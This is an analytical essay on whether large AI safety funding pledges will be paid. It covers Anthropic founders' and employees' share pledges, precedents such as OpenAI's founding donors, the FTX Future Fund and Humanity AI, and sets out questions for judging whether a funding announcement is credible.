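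Agreements of this kind often let shareholders give shares away if the recipient accepts the same limits. A founder could therefore give shares to a charity sooner, but the charity might still be unable to sell them.

Selling on this scale will take time even after the limits end. The founders' pledge covers about 1.4 billion shares, while Anthropic's listing, the largest on record, sold 980 million. Selling them all at once would probably push the price down, as happened with the cryptocurrency tokens that Vitalik Buterin gave away. The price was already volatile on the first day, when it opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

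The founders have one fewer reason than the OpenAI Foundation to hold on to their shares. A company they jointly own, Founder LLC, has a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on important matters. On the reported terms, they could give away most of their ordinary shares and still control Anthropic.

A donor then has to choose a cause, and someone has to find and assess projects. Many employees will probably leave the money in donor-advised funds while they decide, which is reasonable for people with demanding jobs who have suddenly become rich. If a founder sells shares in November 2027, spends six months choosing an adviser and waits another six for a grant recommendation, a research group will receive the money in late 2028.

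There is little evidence of completed gifts. Anthropic gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco soon after the listing, but a company representative said the money did not come from the Public Benefit Fund, and it was not for AI safety. None of the reports on the listing mentions a large gift by a founder. One sceptic had offered to bet that Amodei would report giving less than $1 billion before June 2027. That bet is a poor test of his intentions, because he may not be free to sell his shares until five months after that date.

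### How often billionaires keep such promises

The closest precedent is the Giving Pledge, which signatories can fulfil during their lives or in their wills. Fortune reports that critics have found most signatories have not yet followed through. It gives no count, so readers can't use the finding to estimate how likely the Anthropic founders are to pay. Signatories who are still alive also have time to give, so the finding doesn't show that they have broken their pledge.

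Even with complete records, it is difficult to count kept promises, because a fortune can grow faster than its owner gives it away. Suppose a signatory starts with $10 billion, earns 10% a year on it, and each year gives away 5% of what they then have. After 15 years, the donor has given $11.4 billion and still owns $19.4 billion. A defender could say the donor has given 114% of the original fortune and more than kept the promise, while a critic could use the same records to say the donor has given only 37% of the $30.8 billion they had available to give, which is less than half.

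A study will also find more kept promises if it counts gifts to a donor's own foundation than if it counts only money received by working charities.

Signatories can also come under pressure to withdraw. According to Fortune, the investor Peter Thiel reportedly encouraged Elon Musk to abandon the Giving Pledge, arguing that the money would otherwise go to left-wing nonprofits.

AI safety has a few precedents. OpenAI's founding donors and others had paid 13% of the announced $1 billion by the end of 2019. Grants from Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute came to 75% to 80% of what he had promised. Dustin Moskovitz has become the field's largest donor with the fortune he made at Facebook. These cases are too few to estimate a rate of follow-through, and people in the field are more likely to remember a rich person who became a major donor than one who quietly lost interest.

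### A low and a high estimate

A rough estimate of the yearly money for AI safety multiplies five factors:

yearly AI safety funding = stake value × share pledged × chance of fulfilment × yearly payout × share going to AI safety

The chance of fulfilment here means the fraction of pledged money that donors can be expected to eventually pay. The table applies the formula to the founders' pledges, and separately to the employees' pledges and company match combined. It leaves out the Public Benefit Fund, which has announced no AI safety programme. For employees, the calculation starts with the amount pledged.

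| Factor | Founders, low | Founders, high | Staff and match, low | Staff and match, high |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stake value | $75 billion | $175 billion | | |
| Share pledged | 80% | 80% | | |
| Amount pledged | $60 billion | $140 billion | $33 billion | $77 billion |
| Chance of fulfilment | 15% | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| Yearly payout | 2% | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Share going to AI safety | 5% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
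| Yearly AI safety funding | $9 million | $5.6 billion | $165 million | $5.2 billion |

All the percentages except the 80% pledge are assumptions. In the low cases, the share price falls to half the offer price, and the high cases use the first day's close. For the founders, the chance of fulfilment is close to the OpenAI result in the low case and the Future of Life Institute result in the high case. The figures for staff are higher because of the match and because some of their shares are already in donor-advised funds. A yearly payout of 2% means donors keep most of the money for decades, while 10% is twice the minimum for a private foundation.

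The share going to AI safety is the hardest factor to estimate. The founders left OpenAI partly because of safety concerns, but Amodei has linked the pledge to inequality, and people this rich usually support several causes. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that staff will give mostly to AI safety and to organisations associated with effective altruism, which also support global health and animal welfare.

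This share affects the founders' result most. Raising it alone from 5% to 50% increases the low case from $9 million to $90 million a year. Changing only the chance of fulfilment gives $48 million, only the payout $45 million, and only the stake value $21 million. What the founders decide to support therefore matters more than the share price, which gets most of the attention. For staff, the speed of payment matters most, and raising it to 15% triples the low case to $495 million. Different ranges could change these rankings.

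Together, the low cases come to $174 million a year, which would add about 9% to the $1.85 billion expected across the field in 2026. The high cases come to $10.8 billion a year, almost six times the expected field total. Nearly all of the low figure comes from staff, even though the founders have pledged almost twice as much as the staff and the match combined. A research group checking whether this money is arriving should look first at employees' donor-advised funds.

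Both cases show what donors might give each year once they can sell their shares and have chosen their causes. They are not forecasts for 2027, and the founders might give nothing to AI safety before 2028. Directing the $10.8 billion in the high case would take about 330 to 640 grantmakers, at the workloads estimated earlier for the field's existing 30 to 60.

An older calculation shows how quickly such estimates become outdated. When Anthropic was rumoured to be raising money at a valuation of $60 billion, one observer assumed that founders and staff owned 30% of the company and had full rights to half of those shares. The observer also assumed that a fifth of these people would donate a fifth of their shares over four years. This implied donations of $90 million a year to all causes, before any match. At the listing's valuation of $1.5 trillion, the same assumptions imply $2.25 billion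 a year, although the founders' share of the company has fallen since then.

### Whether the money will favour Anthropic

Critics worry that safety organisations will be less critical of the company whose shares fund their work. Donors who still hold Anthropic shares have the same conflict of interest as the OpenAI Foundation, since a research group they fund could make them poorer by exposing a serious flaw in a Claude model. Even if nobody threatened the group, it might choose to test another company's model first.

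Selling all the shares would remove this conflict. Donors who care about their grantees' independence could sell as soon as the rules allow, and grantees could ask whether they have done so.

A sale wouldn't change what the donors believe, though. People who work at Anthropic mostly think that a company concerned about safety should build advanced AI, and that technical research can make it safe. They may prefer to fund that research rather than campaigns to stop the whole industry, including Anthropic. Critics who regard Anthropic as reckless fear that large amounts of such money would push them out of the field and let the industry cite well-funded research as proof that it takes the danger seriously.

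The company's listing documents give this worry some support. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, concludes that Anthropic plays down the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On this reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow development unless the rest of the industry does too. An organisation that campaigned for Anthropic to slow down alone would be asking its donors to oppose their employer's policy and probably accept a loss on their remaining shares.

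There are good replies to the critics. Groups that don't fit Coefficient Giving's strategy currently have few other sources of funding. Thousands of new donors would disagree about some things, and a few might fund work that Coefficient avoids. Individuals can support lobbying and controversial campaigns more easily than a private foundation can. Alignment research may be worth funding whatever the donor's motives, if the researchers can publish what they find.

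All these donors would owe their wealth to the same share price, which weakens the argument from diversity. If Anthropic's shares collapsed, the donors would all have less to give at once. FTX's recipients faced a more severe version of this risk. Many of the donors would also have learned about AI safety from the same colleagues. The money is most likely to widen the range of work if donors use several independent advisers and let them fund Anthropic's critics.

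### How Coefficient Giving is preparing

Coefficient Giving is planning for "a potential wave of new philanthropic funding", but says it is unclear how much will arrive and when. It has decided to expand the field before the money comes. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar they receive now is worth more than one they receive in two years.

Coefficient has also made its own decisions faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved the $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. Coefficient has made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million in 2026.

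Coefficient has started Project Tailwind to create more organisations that can use the money. The project looks for people who could found ambitious AI safety projects and funds them. Coefficient thinks many of the best candidates now work at leading AI companies, so some Anthropic employees could leave to start organisations that their former colleagues later fund. This would bring in expertise but also tie the field more closely to the company.

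Coefficient is also recruiting more grantmakers, and calls staff time the main limit on its impact. Faster approval eases that limit but leaves less time to find problems in each proposal. Coefficient says it still expects to turn down many proposals, including good ones.

The expansion is risky if the new money comes late or goes to other causes. In 2022 some people left their jobs for work that FTX then failed to fund. Coefficient's approach is safer because Coefficient is itself paying for the growth, in some cases with grants that last two or three years. But a group that triples its staff on a three-year grant will need more funding to cover its larger payroll in the fourth year. If the Anthropic money hasn't arrived by then, either Coefficient will have to pay or the group will have to shrink.

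## How to judge whether an announcement is credible

The table brings together the main cases so far, with the latest usable figures for each.

| Case | Announced | Approved | Paid | Date of figures | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| OpenAI's founding donors, 2015 | $1 billion | no figure | $130.5 million | End of 2019 | No agreed shares; Musk suspended payments |
| Musk to FLI, 2015 | $10 million | $7.5–8 million | up to $8 million | 2018 | About $2 million untraced |
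| Buterin to FLI, 2021 | $665 million | none needed | $500–540 million | 2021 | Tokens fetched less than their paper value |
| FTX Future Fund, 2022 | $100 million to $1 billion | $160–180 million | $70–90 million | November 2022 | Fraud and bankruptcy |
| AI Safety Fund, 2023 | over $10 million | over $5 million | over $5 million | December 2025 | Slow second round; size of first unknown |
| Superalignment Fast Grants, 2023 | $10 million | no figure | $4.9 million | End of 2024 | Other payments, if any, not visible |
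| OpenAI Foundation, 2025 | $25 billion | over $750 million | nearly $200 million | September 2026 | No deadline, few staff, unsold shares |
| Anthropic's founders, staff and company | $257 billion | no figure | no figure | December 2026 | Limits on selling shares |

For Buterin, the paid column shows what FLI raised by selling his tokens. The OpenAI Foundation's figures cover all its programmes, and the Anthropic total uses the offer price of $83 a share.

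None of these donors has verifiably paid the full amount announced, but their situations differ. OpenAI's founding donors never said publicly who would pay what, and investors later replaced them. FTX's recipients will never get the rest of their money. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's shareholders could still pay in full, because they own valuable shares and have had little time to sell them.

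Payments came closest to the announced amount when the donor had already handed over the asset or the recipient had a way to distribute the money. Buterin transferred his tokens before anyone could argue about their value, and FLI chose the first recipients of Musk's money within six months. Donors have paid the least on the two largest promises, but those are also the newest, so these cases can't show whether size or age is responsible.

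### Nine questions and where to look

Journalists and nonprofit leaders have raised several of these questions about the OpenAI Foundation, and the others come from the earlier cases. The last column shows roughly what an outsider would have found about the FTX Future Fund in June 2022, five months before it collapsed.

| Question | Where to look | FTX Future Fund, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Does a named payer have money it can spend now? | The payer's accounts or tax return | Seemed to pass, but had no endowment |
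| Are there dates and yearly amounts? | The announcement or a payment schedule | Passed for 2022 only |
| Is anything binding? | A signed pledge or grant agreement | Approved grants at most |
| Are there staff and a way to apply? | Team page and call for applications | Passed |
| Is there a grantee list that recipients confirm? | The funder's list, recipients' statements and returns | Passed for many grants |
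| Is the money new? | The payer's grants in earlier years | Probably passed |
| How much is for safety? | The stated purpose of each grant | About 15% |
| Can the payer influence the findings? | Grant terms and both sides' board lists | Some shared leaders |
| Has the payer kept earlier promises? | Old announcements and later returns | Too short a record |

The FTX Future Fund does well on these questions because most of them concern how a funder gives money away, and the fund did that quickly and in public. But it depended on FTX for every payment. Recipients could have discovered this by asking how many months of grants the fund could pay if FTX sent nothing more. For any funder that relies on one company, that answer is more useful than an estimate of the donor's wealth.

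The same concern applies to the OpenAI Foundation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, wants the foundation to diversify its assets in case AI valuations fall.

An individual donor's announcement is easier to judge if you know how much money the donor has already given away and can't take back. Forbes India's *Change agents* puts Dustin Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion, and says about $10 billion more is already in Good Ventures, the foundation he shares with his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple can't take back the foundation's money, but they could spend it on causes other than AI.

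A named payer may also be offering something other than money. In September 2026 Mercor, which runs a platform of paid experts, announced $5 million for safety research. Manifund reports that the awards can include those experts' time, so part of the $5 million may be Mercor's own service rather than cash.

Headline totals are easier to compare as yearly amounts. In July 2025 the Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and other funders promised $1 billion over 15 years for AI tools to help people such as public defenders and social workers. That is about $67 million a year. Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations, promised $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year. The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over "three to seven years", which is between about €7 million and €17 million a year.

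The Hewlett Foundation (2026) gave more detail when it announced $100 million over five years for security work on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. It had already announced $10 million in exploratory grants that February and planned another $10 million during 2026. If both sums count towards the $100 million, the first year's grants would total $20 million, which is the yearly amount if the money is spread evenly over five years.

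OpenAI's founding pledge gave no dates, which would have been an early warning. The promises of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders also lack dates, which makes them hard to judge. The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked OpenAI how much the Foundation expected to give each year and what grantmaking infrastructure it had set up, but had not received an answer by the time it published its article.

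Whether a promise is binding is a poor guide to whether the donor will pay. FLI announced only that Musk had "decided to donate" $10 million, yet most of the money reached researchers. FTX's grantees had approved grants and still lost about half the money. Recipients should still budget only for signed grants, since they may have no claim to other promised money.

Staff are a better sign of a working programme than an open call. Coefficient Giving gives more to AI safety than any other funder, and it usually finds grants through its own research. Schmidt Sciences closed three calls in 2026 but had announced no winners by November. The OpenAI Foundation had no application route for AI safety and no more than three named people on its resilience team, so a reader who checked for both would have expected a slow start.

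A grantee list is available only after the announcement, but it is the best evidence that the funder is distributing the money. It doesn't show how much of each grant the funder has paid. ProPublica, for example, had received only a third of its grant from Bankman-Fried's charity when the payments stopped. Recipients can help outsiders check a funder's claims by publishing how much they have received and when.

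The new money in a pledge is the amount above what the donor was already spending on the same work. If a foundation gave $6 million a year to AI projects and now promises $10 million a year for five years, it can announce $50 million, but only $20 million is new. Even new money may add little work if the grantees might have done something similar anyway, as Open Philanthropy suspected of some of FLI's first recipients.

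How much of an announced sum counts as safety funding depends on what the grants pay for, whoever the donor is. According to Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026), the Gates Foundation and Anthropic have committed $200 million to programmes that use Claude to screen vaccine candidates and support health workers and farmers. Anthropic is known for its concern about AI safety, but these programmes are global development work.

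Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation argues that charitable assets need independent governance, and compares OpenAI's restructuring to the conversion of California's nonprofit health insurers in the 1990s. Those insurers had to permanently preserve their charitable assets before they could become for-profit companies, which created separately governed bodies such as the California Endowment. In January 2026, all but one of the OpenAI Foundation's board members also sat on the company's board.

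Donors can reduce this kind of conflict. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Tuna told Forbes India that they did this partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Any large return goes back into philanthropy, so the couple can't profit personally from research that favours Anthropic.

A donor's record of keeping small promises is weak evidence that a much larger one will be paid. In December 2015, Musk would have looked reliable, because FLI was already paying researchers from the $10 million he had promised that January. The $1 billion announced for OpenAI was 100 times as large, and he contributed $38 million towards it.

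Sam Altman's record is mixed too. According to Observer, he pledged $10 million in 2015 to start the lab that became OpenResearch, and later contributed $14 million to its $60 million study of unconditional cash payments. But the only gift to OpenAI that anyone has traced to him is a forgiven loan of about $3.75 million.

Moskovitz and Tuna have the longest record of payment in the field. They have said they want to give away the vast majority of their fortune as quickly as they can. By Forbes India's count, they had donated more than $4 billion, including over $600 million in fiscal 2025. Their donations and remaining fortune add up to about $25 billion, so they had given away only about 16% of the total. At $600 million a year, the remaining $21 billion would last 35 years even without growing. Coefficient's giving has since risen sharply, so this pace may already be out of date.

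### Humanity AI

Ten US foundations launched Humanity AI on 14 October 2025 and promised $500 million over five years. They include the Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Packard foundations and the Omidyar Network. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025), each member must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, the arts, work and security.

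Humanity AI's members can make "aligned" grants from their own budgets or contribute to a pooled fund run by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a charity that manages projects for other donors. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* gives neither each member's share nor the split between aligned and pooled grants, so readers could not tell from it which foundation had fallen behind on its commitment.

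Humanity AI's ten members can afford what they announced. The Ford Foundation alone has a $16 billion endowment, so the 5% payout rule would require it to distribute about $800 million a year, before adjustments. That is eight times what all ten members together would need to spend on Humanity AI in an average year.

Some of the grants are easy to identify. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* lists eight aligned grants, including $2 million each for the AI Now Institute, the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the pooled fund's first awards, made in May 2026. They include $500,000 for each of ten organisations and $3 million for AI Civics, a public education programme led by the research institute Data & Society. Data & Society (2026) confirms that Humanity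 AI supports the programme.

Those awards come to $8 million. The other $10 million in the May headline was for an open call that had not started. When the call opened in September, Humanity AI (2026) announced the same $10 million again. Adding the May and September headlines gives $28 million, but the pooled fund had committed only $18 million and named recipients for only $8 million of it.

MacArthur's grants and the first pooled awards total $18 million with named recipients, or 3.6% of the $500 million. On an even schedule, Humanity AI would have paid $100 million by its first anniversary. Even if it had paid all $18 million by then, the schedule-adjusted ratio based on these grants would be 18%. The true ratio may be higher, because the other nine members may also have made aligned grants, or lower, because neither list gives payment dates. The members' tax returns for 2025 and 2026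 should eventually show how much they paid.

The money also went to a small group of organisations. AI Now, Data & Society and the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalists, appear on both lists and account for $7.5 million of the $18 million. These are separate grants, so the money is not counted twice, but there are fewer recipients than grants.

MacArthur describes the $500 million as "new investments". The money may be new to AI grantmaking without increasing the foundations' total giving, since a foundation can move money from another programme. Several of MacArthur's grants help recipients "scale" or deepen existing work. MacArthur may not have funded that work before, but its earlier grants to the same organisations are worth checking. If each member made an average of $10 million a year in AI grants before the launch, the coalition could reach $500 million without spending anything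 extra.

Very little of the identified money is for AI safety in the narrow sense. None of the stated purposes mentions keeping advanced AI under human control or testing it for dangerous abilities. The closest is AI Now's $2 million for work on national security. The total rises to $6 million, a third of the $18 million, if we also count Brookings's $2 million for work on AI's benefits and risks, $1 million for New America's international dialogue, and $500,000 each for the Council on Foreign Relations and the Partnership on AI. That is a generous count because these grants also cover other subjects.

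The open call is unlikely to raise the share much. It covers education, work and the arts but leaves out democracy and security. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) also rules out projects that are primarily research without community leadership and action, so a laboratory studying how to control AI agents would have had little reason to apply. Grants range from $75,000 to $1 million over up to three years. Humanity AI plans to pay them at the start where feasible, so its payments could soon catch up with its approvals.

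A tracker should not add Humanity AI's $500 million to AI safety philanthropy, because Humanity AI doesn't claim to be an AI safety fund. Its idea of security includes driverless cars and automated lending decisions, and it wants the public to know that Silicon Valley's vision for AI "is not inevitable". That aim could influence findings, because researchers whose work supported the industry's plans might expect less interest from these funders. Humanity AI is a credible source of grants for work on AI's effects on US society, but it appears to have started slowly.

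### Current AI

Current AI's press release *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) introduced the organisation on 11 February at an international AI summit in Paris. It described an "initial $400 million investment" and an aim to raise a total of $2.5 billion over five years. The funders included the French government, Google, Salesforce, the MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations, and AI Collaborative, which is part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy.

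Accounts describe the $400 million differently. Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) called it an initial endowment, which suggests that Current AI already had the money or would soon receive it. Seventeen months later, Stanciuc's *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (2026) described the $400 million as "committed", so some of it could still be unpaid.

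The available evidence doesn't include totals for what the funders have paid Current AI or what it has paid to others, so its disbursement ratio is unknown, not necessarily zero. US tax returns could show only the foundations' shares, though French budget documents might show the government's. A dated list of the contributions Current AI has received would be a much faster way to find out what the funders have paid.

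Progress towards the larger target is easier to assess. Current AI launched with $400 million, 16% of its $2.5 billion target. If it had raised money evenly over five years, it would have had about $720 million in commitments by July 2026, but the figure had not visibly grown from $400 million. Because the $2.5 billion was only an aim, the missing $2.1 billion is neither a broken promise nor funding.

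It is also unknown how much of the $400 million is for safety. In its launch release, Current AI said its plans included widening access to good datasets and investing in open-source tools and infrastructure. By 2026 it was building a free public alternative to the large companies' models. Open tools can help outsiders inspect AI systems and so may make them safer, but a public dataset in a neglected language is not safety research. Until Current AI's grants show otherwise, a cautious tracker would count none of the money as dedicated to safety.

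The two coalitions also share donors. MacArthur supports both, and the Omidyar Network is a member of Humanity AI and the parent of AI Collaborative. If either donor counted its payments to Current AI as aligned grants, the same money would appear in both coalitions' totals. There is no sign of this so far, since MacArthur's published list of aligned grants doesn't include Current AI. A total for philanthropy would also have to leave out the French government's share.

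Current AI named its main funders but not each one's share. It gave a period for its fundraising target but not for its spending, and it has shown no growth in commitments. Its announcement is therefore harder to rely on than Humanity AI's, even though the full $400 million may exist.

### The charge that safety funding is publicity

A company can pay everything it promised and still be giving mainly to improve its image. In late 2025, OpenAI offered $2 million for research on harms from AI. Some observers welcomed the programme, but others called it "grantwashing", according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. The critics argued that small grants could give researchers a conflict of interest and discourage independent inquiry, while leaving the largest risks unaddressed.

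Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, called the OpenAI Foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program", whether it gave away millions or billions. She objects to who controls the money. TechEquity later received $500,000 from Humanity AI to hold the technology industry accountable, so critics of AI companies can find other funders, though probably not enough.

OpenAI's behaviour towards critics made the charge more persuasive. During its lawsuit with Musk, the company subpoenaed several nonprofits, including the San Francisco Foundation, for internal communications about their organising and funding, looking for links to Musk. A company being sued has a legitimate interest in who is helping its opponent, but advocates saw the demands as intimidation. A small group hoping for a grant might well have decided to keep quiet.

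One counterexample is PICO California, a network of faith and community groups that belongs to the Eyes on OpenAI coalition and still received $450,000 from the Foundation. Its director said the grant had no restrictions on advocacy beyond the standard rules for charities, and that PICO would stay active in the coalition. However, groups that had softened their criticism would be unlikely to tell a reporter.

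The OpenAI Foundation says recipients in the 2026 round of its community grants can use any AI tool or none, so the grants don't work like ordinary product promotion either. The foundation may still gain goodwill from the 163 recipient organisations. That would help OpenAI even if none of them became a customer, and the grants could still do a lot of good.

Bret Taylor argues that OpenAI's success pays for more philanthropy by increasing the value of the nonprofit's stake. That is a good answer to people who say OpenAI has abandoned its charity, but depending on the company's success for money also gives the Foundation a conflict of interest.

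One way to judge an announcement is by who chooses the grants, since outsiders can't observe a donor's motives. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project goes through the UK AI Security Institute's existing selection process, and Renaissance Philanthropy administers the grant. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company as saying that its money does not "influence the existing process". That is OpenAI's own assurance, but the arrangement makes it believable. OpenAI gets credit for the gift but doesn't choose among the applicants, so researchers can work on ideas that don't fit its plans.

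The charge that a company is funding research for publicity is more convincing when the company selects the recipients itself, announces a total before it has a budget, or won't say who received the money. In those cases the company gets the publicity whether or not any useful research follows. But even a grant made for publicity can pay for good research if the recipients are free to publish what they find.

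### Objections to these tests

It is more sensible to judge funders by whether they keep to their own timetables than by how fast they pay, so publishing a timetable matters more than starting quickly. Suppose two funders each promise $50 million over five years. One pays $10 million in the first year to groups it has barely checked. The other hires staff, pays $2 million and publishes dates for the rest. Their disbursement ratios are 20% and 4%, but the second may well be the better funder. FTX would have ranked near the top of any list ordered by speed. Humanity AI took almost eleven months to open its call, but it did so in September, before the end of summer, as it had promised in May.

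Some donors also have good reasons for privacy. They may want to protect sensitive work or avoid a flood of requests. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, announced in 2023, would fail the grantee-list test because it has published no grants on its website, but it is contributing about $2 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons.

Donors who want public credit for a total have a weaker case for privacy than those who give quietly and make no claim for outsiders to check. A funder that announces $100 million could protect sensitive recipients and still publish the amount paid each year, the share for safety and the number of grants. An outside auditor could confirm those totals without naming anyone. The figures wouldn't help a research group decide whether to apply, but they would show whether the money was being paid.

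Even an overstated announcement could help the field if the publicity attracts other donors. The Alignment Project's funding nearly doubled after its launch, and the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports grants in eight countries and plans for a second round. But the increase doesn't prove that the launch persuaded later donors, because some may have been negotiating before it, and the institute's reputation may have mattered more than the announcement.

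A donor can use an announcement to attract other funders by making part of the money depend on their contributions. Jaan Tallinn has promised at least $5 million for a prize to encourage AI laboratories to inspect one another's security. He will add up to another $5 million if other funders contribute twice as much, so $10 million from them would bring the prize to $20 million. Announcing the prize as "$5–20 million" shows readers how much is firm and how much depends on further fundraising. A headline of $20 million might attract the same donors, but it would mislead laboratories deciding whether to take part.

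An exaggerated total can also discourage donors, because they may think a cause already has enough money. Donations to OpenAI stopped before they reached a seventh of the $1 billion announced, but nobody knows whether it would have raised more or less by announcing a smaller figure.

The most serious objection is that the eight cases in the table are not a random sample. They were included because they were large, controversial or unusually well documented. Even if they had been chosen at random and exactly half had paid in full, the share of all announcements paid in full could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. The way they were chosen makes the uncertainty greater still.

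Smaller promises attract little attention, whether they succeed or fail. Grantmaking.ai, a project housed under Manifund, offered $1 million and had distributed all of it to 33 projects by July 2026. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which pays for work on AI systems that accept correction, promised at least $200,000 during 2026. By October it had awarded $132,000 in grants and $75,000 in prizes, exceeding its minimum. By contrast, the Navigation Fund's $20 million a year for AI safety disappeared from its website, and most readers would not have noticed.

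The tests therefore can't give the probability that a donor will pay. To estimate it, someone would have to list every AI safety announcement made in one year before knowing the outcomes. They would save the original wording and answer the nine questions on the day of each announcement, then ask funders and recipients each year how much had been paid and compare the payments with those answers. A list of announcements from 2026 could give the first useful results around 2031, when many of the five-year promises fall due.
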